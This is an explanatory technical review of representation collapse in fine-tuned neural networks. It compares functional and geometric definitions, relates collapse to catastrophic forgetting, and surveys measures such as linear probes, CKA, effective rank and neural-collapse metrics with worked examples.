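# Representation collapse during fine-tuning of pretrained models: what it is, how it is measured, and whether it predicts poor generalisation

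## What is representation collapse, and how does it differ from forgetting?

Representation collapse is a loss of useful information inside a neural network. It can occur when developers train a network on broad data and then train it further on one narrow task. The network improves at that task, but its representation, or internal description, of each input becomes less useful for other purposes. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan et al., 2020) introduced the term in research on language models, and it has since spread to other fields, including molecular modelling. Some researchers use it to mean a drop in the representation's usefulness, and others a change in its shape. Much of the disagreement about whether collapse matters comes from confusing these two meanings.

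### Features, heads and fine-tuning

Developers usually train a modern network in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a very large dataset through a generic exercise such as predicting missing words. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Suppose a company fine-tunes a sentence encoder, a network that converts a sentence into a list of numbers, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. If representation collapse has occurred, the fine-tuned encoder will be a worse starting point than the pretrained one for new tasks such as sorting sentences by topic or judging entailment (whether one sentence follows from another).

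The network has two parts. The feature map, f, turns an input x into a vector of numbers, called the representation or features of x. The head, g, turns that vector into a probability for each possible label, so the network's prediction is g(f(x)). The head is usually a single linear layer, which computes one weighted sum of the features per label, and the network predicts the label with the largest sum. Full fine-tuning changes the weights of both parts. A developer can instead freeze f and train only g, in which case the features stay as they were after pretraining and cannot collapse. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* that freezing f can reduce performance on the fine-tuning task, which is why developers often update the whole network.

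One feature map can serve many heads because each head uses only part of the vector. The feature vectors of positive and negative reviews differ along some direction, and the sentiment head in effect measures how far a sentence lies along it. Sentences about sport differ from sentences about politics along another direction. As long as f(x) preserves both differences, a developer can train a topic head on a modest number of labelled sentences without changing f.

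The sentiment encoder can "generalise" in several senses. In-distribution performance is its accuracy on new film reviews from the same source as the training reviews. Out-of-distribution performance is its accuracy at the same task on data that differ systematically from the training reviews, such as restaurant reviews or social media posts. Transfer performance is the accuracy that a new head reaches on a different task, such as topic classification, using the fine-tuned features.

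A model can appear to retain earlier tasks in standard tests even when it can no longer do them under slightly different conditions. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, trained a robot-control model on sequences of ten tasks, mixing in stored examples of earlier tasks. On the standard test scenes, success on earlier tasks changed by less than four percentage points on average in each of four task suites. When the researchers altered conditions such as the lighting, camera angle or layout of objects, success on those tasks fell by 16 to 48 points from the level reached just after learning, often to nearly zero within one or two further tasks. They tested only one model with one random seed, so the size of these drops may differ in other systems.

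*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) describes a milder gap in models that predict the properties of molecules and materials. It reports that a fine-tuned model beat one trained from scratch by 16.9% in-distribution but by only 9.7% out-of-distribution, and attributes the shortfall to representation collapse. "Collapse" here means that fine-tuning lost part of the benefit of pretraining. A collapsed model may still be better than one without pretraining, as this one was even out-of-distribution.

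### The 2020 definition

Aghajanyan and colleagues define representational collapse as "the degradation of generalizable representations of pre-trained models during the fine-tuning stage". They add that the definition does not depend on any particular fine-tuning task and concerns how well the features serve a large set of tasks taken together. An encoder that became worse at topic, entailment, paraphrase and grammar tasks would therefore be a stronger example of collapse than one that became worse only at topic tasks.

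They also describe collapse as fine-tuning reducing the wide range of information in the features to the smaller set needed for the immediate task and the particular training set. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the features of a sentence might still encode its tone but hardly anything about its subject. The training set matters as well as the task, because features that encode only the cues peculiar to film reviews will also work badly on restaurant reviews, where the task is the same. Razdaibiedina and colleagues explicitly describe collapse as a distortion that limits how well the features generalise to other domains, styles or tasks.

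Aghajanyan and colleagues reject measuring such a loss by how far the features have moved from their pretrained values, because features can move without losing information. Adding the same constant to every feature vector changes all the distances from the pretrained values, yet a new head can absorb the constant and predict exactly as well as before. Rotating or rescaling the whole space is equally harmless. Squashing every vector onto a single line, however, can lose information, since sentences that used to lie far apart may now coincide.

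The harmless changes differ from the harmful one in that they can be undone. If some function φ turns the fine-tuned features back into the pretrained ones, no information has been lost. How much counts as lost depends on which functions are allowed, because a deep and wide network may reconstruct the old features even from badly degraded ones, as Razdaibiedina and colleagues note. Researchers commonly allow only linear functions and train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to frozen features. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on sentiment and probed it on six other language tasks. A failed probe shows that a linear classifier can no longer easily extract the information, though it may survive in a form that only a more complicated head could use.

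### A loss of function and a change of shape

The second description, in which a wide range shrinks to a smaller set, suggests a cloud of feature vectors that once filled a large space and now fills a small one. This geometric picture illustrates the definition but should not be confused with it.

Fine-tuned features have collapsed in the functional sense when a linear head performs worse on them than on the pretrained features across a broad range of tasks other than the one used for fine-tuning. In symbols, A(T, f₁) < A(T, f₀) across those tasks, where f₀ is the pretrained feature map, f₁ is the fine-tuned one, and A(T, f) is the best test accuracy that a linear head can reach on task T from features f.

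The geometric sense of collapse doesn't depend on a task. It describes how the variance of the features, computed over many inputs, is spread across the available directions. Features have collapsed in this sense when fine-tuning has concentrated their variance in fewer directions or packed the vectors into tight clusters. These clusters can form one per label, a pattern called neural collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes this pattern as often beneficial.

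A simple example shows why neither sense implies the other. Suppose the pretrained encoder's features vary equally along 1,000 independent directions, one of which carries sentiment and another topic. If fine-tuning flattens the other 998, the collapse is extreme by any geometric measure, yet sentiment and topic heads work as well as before. If fine-tuning instead flattens only the topic direction, the features still vary equally along 999 directions and no summary of their overall shape would change much, but the topic head performs no better than chance.

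Real embeddings come close to the first case. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first few numbers in each feature vector from several text-embedding models and trained classifiers on them. Two of the large models lost very little classification accuracy when their vectors were cut to 8 dimensions, about 0.2% of the original number. With 2 dimensions, one of them scored 76.34, slightly above the 75.69 that an older model scored with all 1,024 of its dimensions.

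Retrieval, which ranks documents by finer differences in meaning, got worse much sooner. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports the same contrast for one of these models, whose vectors have 3,584 dimensions. Classification scores stayed nearly flat down to 256 dimensions, while retrieval scores had already fallen at 1,024. Both experiments show that the harm from losing a direction depends on the task, which a measure based only on the shape of the features cannot capture. However, they removed dimensions after training, so they do not show what fine-tuning does.

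The opposite case can be constructed exactly. *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula for erasing one concept from a set of features while moving the features as little as possible. The method rescales the features so that all directions have equal variance, finds the directions that correlate with the concept, removes them, and undoes the rescaling. Afterwards, no linear predictor that uses the features can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). For a two-way label such as sport against politics, the erasure removes a single direction. Applying it to the sentence encoder would make the topic head useless but leave hundreds of other directions in place. LEACE is a deliberate edit, and ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to remove a concept so cleanly, but the construction shows that intact geometry does not guarantee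 intact function.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting, an older idea that inspired Aghajanyan and colleagues, is a sharp decline in performance on an earlier task after training on a later one. Suppose the company had first trained the encoder and a head on topic, then fine-tuned the encoder on sentiment and reattached the old topic head. If topic accuracy has fallen sharply, the features may no longer separate topics, or they may still separate them well but along directions that the old head does not use.

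*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an example in which the order of the features is shuffled and the head is left unchanged. The head then multiplies every feature by the wrong weight, so the standard measure shows total forgetting, although no information has been lost. The paper therefore defines representation forgetting as the drop in accuracy between the best linear classifier for the old task fitted before the new training and one fitted afterwards. On several standard benchmarks, this drop was often small where the standard measure showed a heavy loss.

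In an earlier image-classification experiment, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) also found that information survived forgetting. For two kinds of network, a linear model trained on the network's internal activations after forgetting came within about a percentage point of the original accuracy. However, it relied more heavily on earlier layers than a linear model trained before forgetting. This shows that the information survived somewhere in the network, which is a weaker finding than survival in the last layer, whose activations the head uses.

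In language models, outputs can also change before features do. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth training step. Its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after that point, and until then a little training on French restored the language at once. In a companion experiment with an artificial grammar, the delay was orders of magnitude longer. In that experiment, the time needed to suppress the old behaviour scaled with the inverse of the learning rate, while the time needed to damage the features scaled with its inverse square, which is good evidence that these are two different processes.

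In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about invented people and then fine-tuned it on facts about new ones. Recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered although those facts never reappeared in the training data, and only later eroded for good. According to their analysis, fine-tuning had shifted all the old representations in the same direction, which hid the facts but left the representations' relative positions mostly intact. When the researchers subtracted this shift, the sudden collapse in recall disappeared. The shift is like the harmless constant added in the 2020 counterexample, except that training produced it. It also makes the vectors point in more similar directions, so a geometric measure based on their similarity would register a collapse while the facts were still there.

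*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined unlearning, the deliberate attempt to remove knowledge from a model, in image classifiers whose accuracy on the targeted class had fallen to zero or nearly zero. For four of the unlearning methods, linear probes still identified that class 70% to 83% of the time. A model retrained without the class scored 45.1% on the same test, so part of a high probe score reflects general visual features rather than surviving knowledge of the class.

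Forgetting is still a real effect. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) fitted a linear map to realign the features of image classifiers after they had learned a second task. The map restored most of the lost performance on the first task, but some of the loss remained for all but one of the training methods. This suggests that part of the information had become unreadable or was gone.

Collapse can also occur when there is nothing to forget. The company's encoder may never have learned a topic task, so it has no earlier topic score to lose, but its features may still have become less useful to a topic head. Razdaibiedina and colleagues therefore judge collapse by the expressive power of the features, regardless of performance on the pretraining task. Unchanged outputs don't guarantee that the features are still as useful, either. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*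 (2026) compares language models whose outputs agree on most of their pretraining text but which generalise very differently after the same fine-tuning. Training a weak model to copy a strong one's outputs did not transfer the advantage, but training it to copy the strong one's features did, at least partly.

### Other collapses, and the question to answer

Two similar terms, model collapse and dimensional collapse, come from other areas of research. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as the degeneration of successive generations of models that learn from data produced by their predecessors, though *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) counts eight competing definitions in the literature. Dimensional collapse is a term from self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled data.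 *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent et al., 2021) uses it for feature vectors that end up spanning only part of the space available to them.

Geometric measures are worth taking seriously partly because *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) cites studies in which dimensional collapse was a good proxy for performance on later tasks. Such a proxy would be valuable because it needs no labels and no list of future tasks. In language models, however, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found lower accuracy on a set of science questions where the features used more dimensions. These results leave open whether a collapse in the sentiment encoder's features during fine-tuning means that it will generalise badly to new film reviews, to other kinds of review, or to topic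 and entailment.

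## How is collapse measured, and what does each measure miss?

Researchers test for functional collapse by training new heads on the fine-tuned features, and for geometric collapse by computing statistics of the feature vectors. The statistics are much easier to obtain because most need no labels and no second task. But each leaves out information that a later head might use, and several can change even when the features remain equally useful.

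Most of the measures start from the spectrum of the features, a list of how much the features vary in different directions. To compute it, a researcher runs n inputs through the sentence encoder, stacks the resulting feature vectors, each with d numbers, as the rows of a matrix Z, and centres Z by subtracting the average feature vector from every row. The covariance matrix of the features is then Σ = ZᵀZ/(n − 1). The spectrum is the list of its eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, which are the variances along d perpendicular directions, from the one in which the features vary most to the one in which they vary least.

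### Linear probes

Linear probes directly measure how well a linear classifier can perform a task using a model's features. The drop caused by fine-tuning is the probe's accuracy on the pretrained features minus its accuracy on the fine-tuned ones. The pretrained accuracy is needed because low accuracy after fine-tuning may only mean that the task is hard.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues fine-tuned on eight tasks in turn and each time averaged the probe scores over 12 others. This average depends heavily on which tasks are included. If fine-tuning on sentiment erases information about topic but preserves information about grammar, the average will fall slightly over ten grammar tasks and two topic tasks, but sharply over two grammar tasks and ten topic tasks. No list covers every task a future user might care about, and each added task requires another labelled dataset and another round of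 training. Razdaibiedina and colleagues give this as their reason for also wanting geometric measures.

In principle, a linear head can perform equally well after any invertible linear change to the features, because its weights can undo the change. In practice, the scale of each direction matters because gradient descent on a linear model fits the high-variance directions of its input first, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If training stops early, the head may make little use of low-variance directions. For example, if fine-tuning shrank the topic direction to a hundredth of its former size, probe accuracy on topic could fall even though the information was still there.

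### Distance and similarity to the pretrained features

The simplest geometric comparison sums the squared distance that each input's feature vector has moved, D = Σ ‖f₀(x) − f₁(x)‖². The harmless shift in the 2020 counterexample adds the same vector c to the features of all n inputs, which raises D from zero to n‖c‖².

Razdaibiedina and colleagues use a less strict version as a penalty during training. It is the smallest value of Σ ‖f₀(x) − φ(f₁(x))‖² over all functions φ in some chosen class. If that class contains every linear function with an offset, the harmless changes add nothing to the penalty, which then measures only the part of the pretrained features that no linear function of the fine-tuned ones can reproduce. This is closer to the functional definition of collapse, but it still weights each pretrained direction by its variance, not its usefulness. In the earlier toy encoder,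 with 1,000 equally varying directions, losing the topic direction would leave only 0.1% of the variance unexplained.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two sets of features without matching them vector by vector. Kornblith and colleagues start from the similarities between inputs: two representations are alike if they agree on which pairs of inputs are close together. Let X and Y be the centred feature matrices for the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. Then

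CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if a constant is added to the features, or if the whole space rotates or changes scale, but it changes if some directions stretch relative to others.

Kornblith and colleagues chose this last property because, as they prove, an index unaffected by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between full-rank representations with at least as many features as inputs. The drawback is that CKA depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance. Flattening only the topic direction of the toy encoder makes a topic head useless, yet the CKA with the pretrained features is still √(999/1000), or about 0.9995. Flattening the 998 directions that carry neither sentiment nor topic lowers the CKA to √(2/1000), or about 0.04, but harms neither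 head.

Experiments have produced similar mismatches in real networks. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work in which researchers altered several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, while the network's function hardly changed. It also describes a comparison on language and image models in which orthogonal Procrustes distance generally tracked changes in behaviour more closely than CKA did. This measure rotates one set of features to match the other as closely as possible and records the remaining gap. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so a score of 0.8 does not show how much function two networks share. CKA is also symmetric, so a low score shows that the features changed but not which version works better for other tasks.

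### How many directions the features use

Effective rank is a way of counting directions that gives less weight to the weak ones. It first divides each eigenvalue by their sum, pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ, so that the pᵢ are shares of the total variance. It then takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is k. Rotating the features or multiplying them all by the same number does not change the result.

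Papers use the same name for a second quantity. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to the singular values of the uncentred feature matrix. For centred features, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots narrows the gap between strong and weak directions, so this version gives a higher count whenever the spectrum is uneven. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* computes the eigenvalue version but calls it RankMe.

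The two versions can give very different values. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, computed both on the same middle-layer features of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, before any fine-tuning. On a scale from 1 to 1,024, RankMe was 120, while the eigenvalue version was 1.06 because a single direction held 99.5% of the variance. Since the eigenvalue version was already near its minimum in a healthy model, it could not reveal a collapse at that layer.

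Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe to choose between self-supervised pretraining runs without labels, and they advise comparing only runs of the same method. They left fine-tuning out of their evaluation because it can alter what the network learned in pretraining, so they did not validate RankMe for monitoring fine-tuning.

The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², is another soft count. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it and the ordinary rank both equal D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank to D + 1 but barely changes the participation ratio, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. Squaring the eigenvalues gives the largest ones more influence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute both soft counts in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*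 because effective rank responds more to the many weak directions and the participation ratio to the few strong ones.

Another approach measures how quickly the spectrum falls. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), the decay exponent α summarises them all, and a larger α means that the features concentrate in fewer directions. *Tracing the Representation Geometry* points out that α, unlike effective rank, does not change with the number of features, which helps when comparing models of different widths. But α means little if the spectrum does not follow a power law, and Garrido and colleagues object that this assumption is known to fail in collapsed representations. When most of the spectrum has dropped to nearly zero, the fitted slope depends largely on which eigenvalues the researcher includes.

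Razdaibiedina and colleagues propose two further measures, the geometric and harmonic means of the k largest eigenvalues:

GM-k = (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_k)^(1/k) and HM-k = k / (1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_k).

The formula for HM-k printed in their paper omits the factor k from the numerator, which matters when comparing values across different k. Both means approach zero if the features barely vary along even one of the k directions. The features in these experiments typically occupied about 20 dimensions, so the product over the whole spectrum was always zero. The researchers instead used k = 5, 10 and 20, so the measures ignore everything beyond the twentieth direction.

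Here the eigenvalues come from the Gram matrix, which contains the inner product of every pair of feature vectors. Razdaibiedina and colleagues neither centre this matrix nor divide it by the number of inputs, so GM-k and HM-k tend to rise when the researcher adds inputs, when all the vectors get longer, or when they all move away from the origin together.

### A worked example

Suppose an encoder has four features. Its eigenvalues are (4, 4, 4, 4) before fine-tuning and (13, 1, 1, 1) afterwards. The total variance is still 16, but most of it now lies in one direction. The last column of the table shows the second case with every feature vector doubled in length, which multiplies each variance by four. The harmonic mean includes the factor k.

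| Measure | (4, 4, 4, 4) | (13, 1, 1, 1) | (52, 4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 4 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 4 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 1.90 | 7.60 |
| Harmonic mean | 4 | 1.30 | 5.20 |
| Fitted decay exponent | 0 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

All the measures change from the first column to the second, but by different amounts. The eigenvalue version of effective rank suggests that the encoder has lost half of its directions, while the singular-value version suggests a loss of less than a fifth. Doubling the length of the vectors raises the geometric mean to 7.60, well above the value for the evenly spread features, even though it makes no difference to a head, whose weights can be halved to compensate. The fitted exponent describes the second spectrum poorly, because a power law with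 that exponent predicts eigenvalues of about 8.5, 2.3, 1.1 and 0.6.

None of these numbers depends on what the directions encode. If the variance along the direction that encodes topic falls from 4 to 1, a well-trained topic head can still predict topic as accurately as before if the distances between topics and the noise around them shrank in proportion, but it will do worse if the noise stayed the same, even though the spectrum is identical in both cases.

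### Average cosine similarity and "rogue" dimensions

Researchers often measure anisotropy as the average cosine similarity over many random pairs of feature vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. An average near 1 means the vectors lie in a narrow cone, which looks like collapse.

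For vectors of equal length, however, the average cosine depends almost entirely on how far the cloud's centre is from the origin. Over many pairs, it is approximately the squared length of the mean vector divided by the squared length of an individual vector. A cloud far from the origin therefore has an average cosine close to 1 even if it spreads evenly in every direction around its own centre. Centring the features first does not solve this problem, because the centred vectors sum to zero and, if their lengths are similar, their average cosine is close to zero whatever the cloud's shape.

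A high average cosine similarity may come from very few dimensions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of words and word fragments, using four language models with 768 dimensions per layer. One to five "rogue" dimensions dominated the result in the later layers of every model. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, the activation of the dimension that contributed most averaged 180, while the other dimensions averaged about −0.08.

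The rogue dimensions also determined which pairs of words looked similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from XLNet's final layer, similarities computed from the remaining 767 explained less than 3% of the variance in the original similarities. They also set individual dimensions to zero and found that the ones that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. Fine-tuning could therefore change average cosine similarity a great deal by shifting the values in one dimension, with little effect on the model's predictions.

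Their remedy is to standardise the features by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities between particular words then agreed better with human judgements. The correction is less useful for measuring collapse, because it also moves the centre of the cloud to the origin, and the average cosine similarity then measures little.

### Neural collapse

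The measures so far ignore labels. Neural collapse, by contrast, describes how features arrange themselves around the classes that a network learned to distinguish. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, reviews the pattern, which tends to appear when a classifier continues training after it already labels every training example correctly. It has four properties:

- NC1, variability collapse: the last-layer features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
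- NC2, simplex arrangement: the class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart, at the largest angles possible.
- NC3, self-duality: the head's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
- NC4, nearest mean: the head assigns each input to the class whose mean is closest.

In the NC2 simplex, two class means sit at opposite ends of a line, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. For K classes, the cosine between any two centred means is −1/(K − 1), and the means span K − 1 dimensions. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) uses the effective rank of the class means to test for the simplex, since it equals K − 1 when the arrangement is complete. Full neural collapse can therefore produce a tiny effective rank or a fairly large one, depending on the number of labels. It leaves a two-class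 sentiment encoder with one direction of variation on its training data, and a 100-class image model with 99.

The usual measure of NC1 compares two covariance matrices. The within-class covariance, Σ_W, describes how features scatter around their own class mean, and the between-class covariance, Σ_B, describes how the class means scatter around their centre. Then

NC1 = (1/K) trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B. An ordinary inverse does not usually exist, because K class means vary in at most K − 1 directions. Lower values mean tighter classes relative to the distances between them.

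Because of the pseudo-inverse, NC1 ignores variation in directions where the class means do not differ. Suppose a sentiment encoder has two features. Positive and negative reviews have means of +1 and −1 on the first, with a variance of 0.01 around each mean. The second feature carries topic and has the same mean and a variance of 1 in both classes. NC1 is then 0.01/2 = 0.005, which looks like nearly complete collapse, although the second feature still carries the topic information.

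Some papers, including *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) and *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), use the name NC1 for a simpler ratio, trace(Σ_W)/trace(Σ_B), which counts variation in every direction. For the two-feature encoder, this ratio is 1.01, about 200 times the other figure, and suggests hardly any collapse.

A third measure of the same property, class-distance normalised variance or CDNV, comes from *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021). For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ and total variances V₁ and V₂, it is

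CDNV = (V₁ + V₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

and researchers average it over all pairs of classes. In the example it is 2.02/8, or about 0.25. It avoids the pseudo-inverse, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, describe as expensive to compute for large models. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) notes that CDNV measures how separable each pair of classes is, where related measures are more global. In the image experiments of *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, CDNV and the covariance-based measure behaved in much the same way. The toy encoder therefore shows how far the formulas can diverge, and they may often agree in practice.

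All of these measures need labels, and their values depend on which labeled data the researcher uses. If the topic direction in the sentiment encoder were flattened, NC1 would stay near zero with sentiment labels but become very large with topic labels, because the topic means would almost coincide. Li and colleagues compute NC1 for pretrained features on the source data, and for both pretrained and fine-tuned features on the downstream data. A low value on source data means the features fit the old classes tightly, while a low value on downstream data before fine-tuning means the new classes are already well separated. Two claims about "more collapsed" models may therefore concern different properties, which matters for the dispute over whether neural collapse helps transfer.

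There is no agreed value at which neural collapse begins. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the measures never reach exactly zero in practice and that their scales vary with the architecture and dataset. In its experiments, the lowest values were around 0.1 for NC2 and NC3 and about 0.01 for NC1. The paper therefore compares each network's values with those before training and with the lowest found in any run.

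An average pairwise cosine of −1/(K − 1) between class means is not evidence that they form a simplex, although it is commonly cited as such. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that any K vectors of equal length that sum to zero have exactly this average, however they are arranged. For example, four class means at the corners of a square have two pairs with a cosine of −1 and four pairs with a cosine of 0, so the average is −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron. Abrahao withdraws some earlier claims of the same project for this reason. A valid test has to use the individual pairs, as *Neural Collapse Dynamics* does by averaging each cosine's absolute distance from −1/(K − 1).

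Abrahao also found that a spurious hundredfold trend with model size came from a variant of CDNV that depends on the number of features. The standard formula showed no consistent trend. Separation is also misleading when classes are defined by clustering the features, because such classes will look well separated whatever the features encode. Random Gaussian clouds with the same covariance as the real features reproduced most of the separation found this way.

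In language models, the choice of classes is open to question. Abrahao treats the next token (a word or word fragment) as the label of each context. In 13 of 14 pretrained models, differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79% to 91% of the variance. In a measure of neural collapse, all of this variance counts as variation that has not collapsed, but Abrahao argues that it stores information about the context that the model needs for its predictions.

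### Choices that change a reading

After choosing a formula, a researcher still has to choose a layer. In the Qwen model that Wang measured, effective rank computed from eigenvalues was 1.06 in the middle layer and 193 in the last. Rescaling every token's feature vector to the same length raised the middle-layer value to 309 but left the last-layer value at 192, with no training between measurements. Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe on the output of a projector, a small extra network that developers discard after pretraining, and use it to predict how well features from an earlier layer will perform.

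The choice of tokens matters because language models often give the first token of a sequence an extremely large activation in their middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that such a token creates one dominant singular value. Across six models, changes in the length of that token's feature vector correlated at about −0.9 with changes in the entropy of the features. Including or excluding one token per sequence can therefore considerably change the apparent number of directions. The severity varies, however. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) sampled tokens at random and found that the largest dimension held only about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models.

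Some researchers use only the representation of each input's last token, as *Tracing the Representation Geometry* does, because the model predicts the next token from it. Liu and colleagues propose separate measurements for the prompt, the early and late parts of the response, and any written-out reasoning. They argue that fine-tuning might make a model's reasoning uniform while leaving its representation of the prompt intact, and that averaging over all tokens would obscure the difference.

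Centring can reverse the direction of a result. Wang damaged three copies of Qwen by fine-tuning them at 15 times the normal learning rate. Without centring, RankMe rose in two of the three copies, by 14.4 and 10.5. With centring, it fell in all three, by 4.7 to 16.4. According to Wang, researchers who report RankMe rarely state which version they used.

The inputs need to stay the same before and after fine-tuning, or a change in the data will look like a change in the model. Liu and colleagues use a fixed collection of 12,000 texts, balanced across subjects such as mathematics, code and general facts. A narrow collection, such as film reviews alone, can mislead because its texts differ from each other in fewer ways than a broad sample does. Even an undamaged encoder may use few directions to represent them, and the measurement cannot show what happened to the encoder's features for other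 text.

The number of inputs also limits the result, since n centred vectors can span at most n − 1 directions. Chun and colleagues show that the bias persists well beyond this limit. Under simplifying assumptions, the measured participation ratio γ̂ relates to the true value γ approximately as

1/γ̂ ≈ 1/n + 1/m + 1/γ,

where m is the number of recorded units. The middle term covers experiments that record only a sample of the units, as in neuroscience, and disappears if the researcher is interested only in the units that were recorded. With a true value of 500, the formula then gives about 476 for 10,000 inputs and 250 for 500 inputs. A researcher who measured the pretrained model on the larger set and the fine-tuned model on the smaller one would see the dimensionality fall by almost half without any change in the features.

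Chun and colleagues correct for this by leaving out the terms that cause the bias, which are those that pair an input or unit with itself. Noise biases the estimate in the opposite direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages features over a limited number of contexts and explains that the resulting error, spread roughly evenly over all directions, inflates the participation ratio. It removes both biases by splitting the contexts into two halves and using only the covariance between them. For RankMe, Garrido and colleagues found that 25,600 samples gave a highly accurate estimate in their setting.

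Some papers measure the network's weights instead of its activations. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models and computed the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that convert final features into a score for each token in the vocabulary. This rank had little correlation with the effective rank of the final-layer features. Measuring weights requires no input data, but a low rank in the unembedding matrix is not evidence that the features have collapsed.

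The table below lists the measures as defined in this section. "Shift" means adding the same vector to all the features, and "scale" means multiplying them by the same number.

| Measure | Formula | Labels needed? | Unchanged by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A(T, f₀) − A(T, f₁) | Yes, for each task | Shift, rotation, scale, if the head trains fully | Covers only the chosen tasks |
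| Distance from pretrained features | Σ ‖f₀(x) − f₁(x)‖² | No | Moving both sets of features together | Counts harmless shifts and rotations as damage |
| CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖) | No | Shift, rotation, scale | Barely registers the loss of a low-variance direction |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ from covariance eigenvalues | No | Shift, rotation, scale | One huge direction can hold it near 1 |
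| RankMe | The same, with pᵢ from singular values of uncentred features | No | Rotation, scale | Depends on the mean; papers use the name for two quantities |
| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | No | Shift, rotation, scale | Too low with few inputs, too high with noise |
| Decay exponent | α in λᵢ ∝ i^(−α) | No | Shift, rotation, scale | Assumes a power law |
| Average cosine similarity | Mean of u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) over pairs | No | Rotation, scale | Depends on the mean and a few rogue dimensions |
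| GM-k and HM-k | Geometric and harmonic means of the top k Gram eigenvalues | No | Rotation | Change with vector length and number of inputs |
| NC1 | (1/K) trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) | Yes | Shift, rotation, scale | Omits variation outside the class-mean directions |
| CDNV | (V₁ + V₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²), averaged over pairs | Yes | Shift, rotation, scale | Counts useful variation within a class as scatter |

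## What do probes show about features after fine-tuning?

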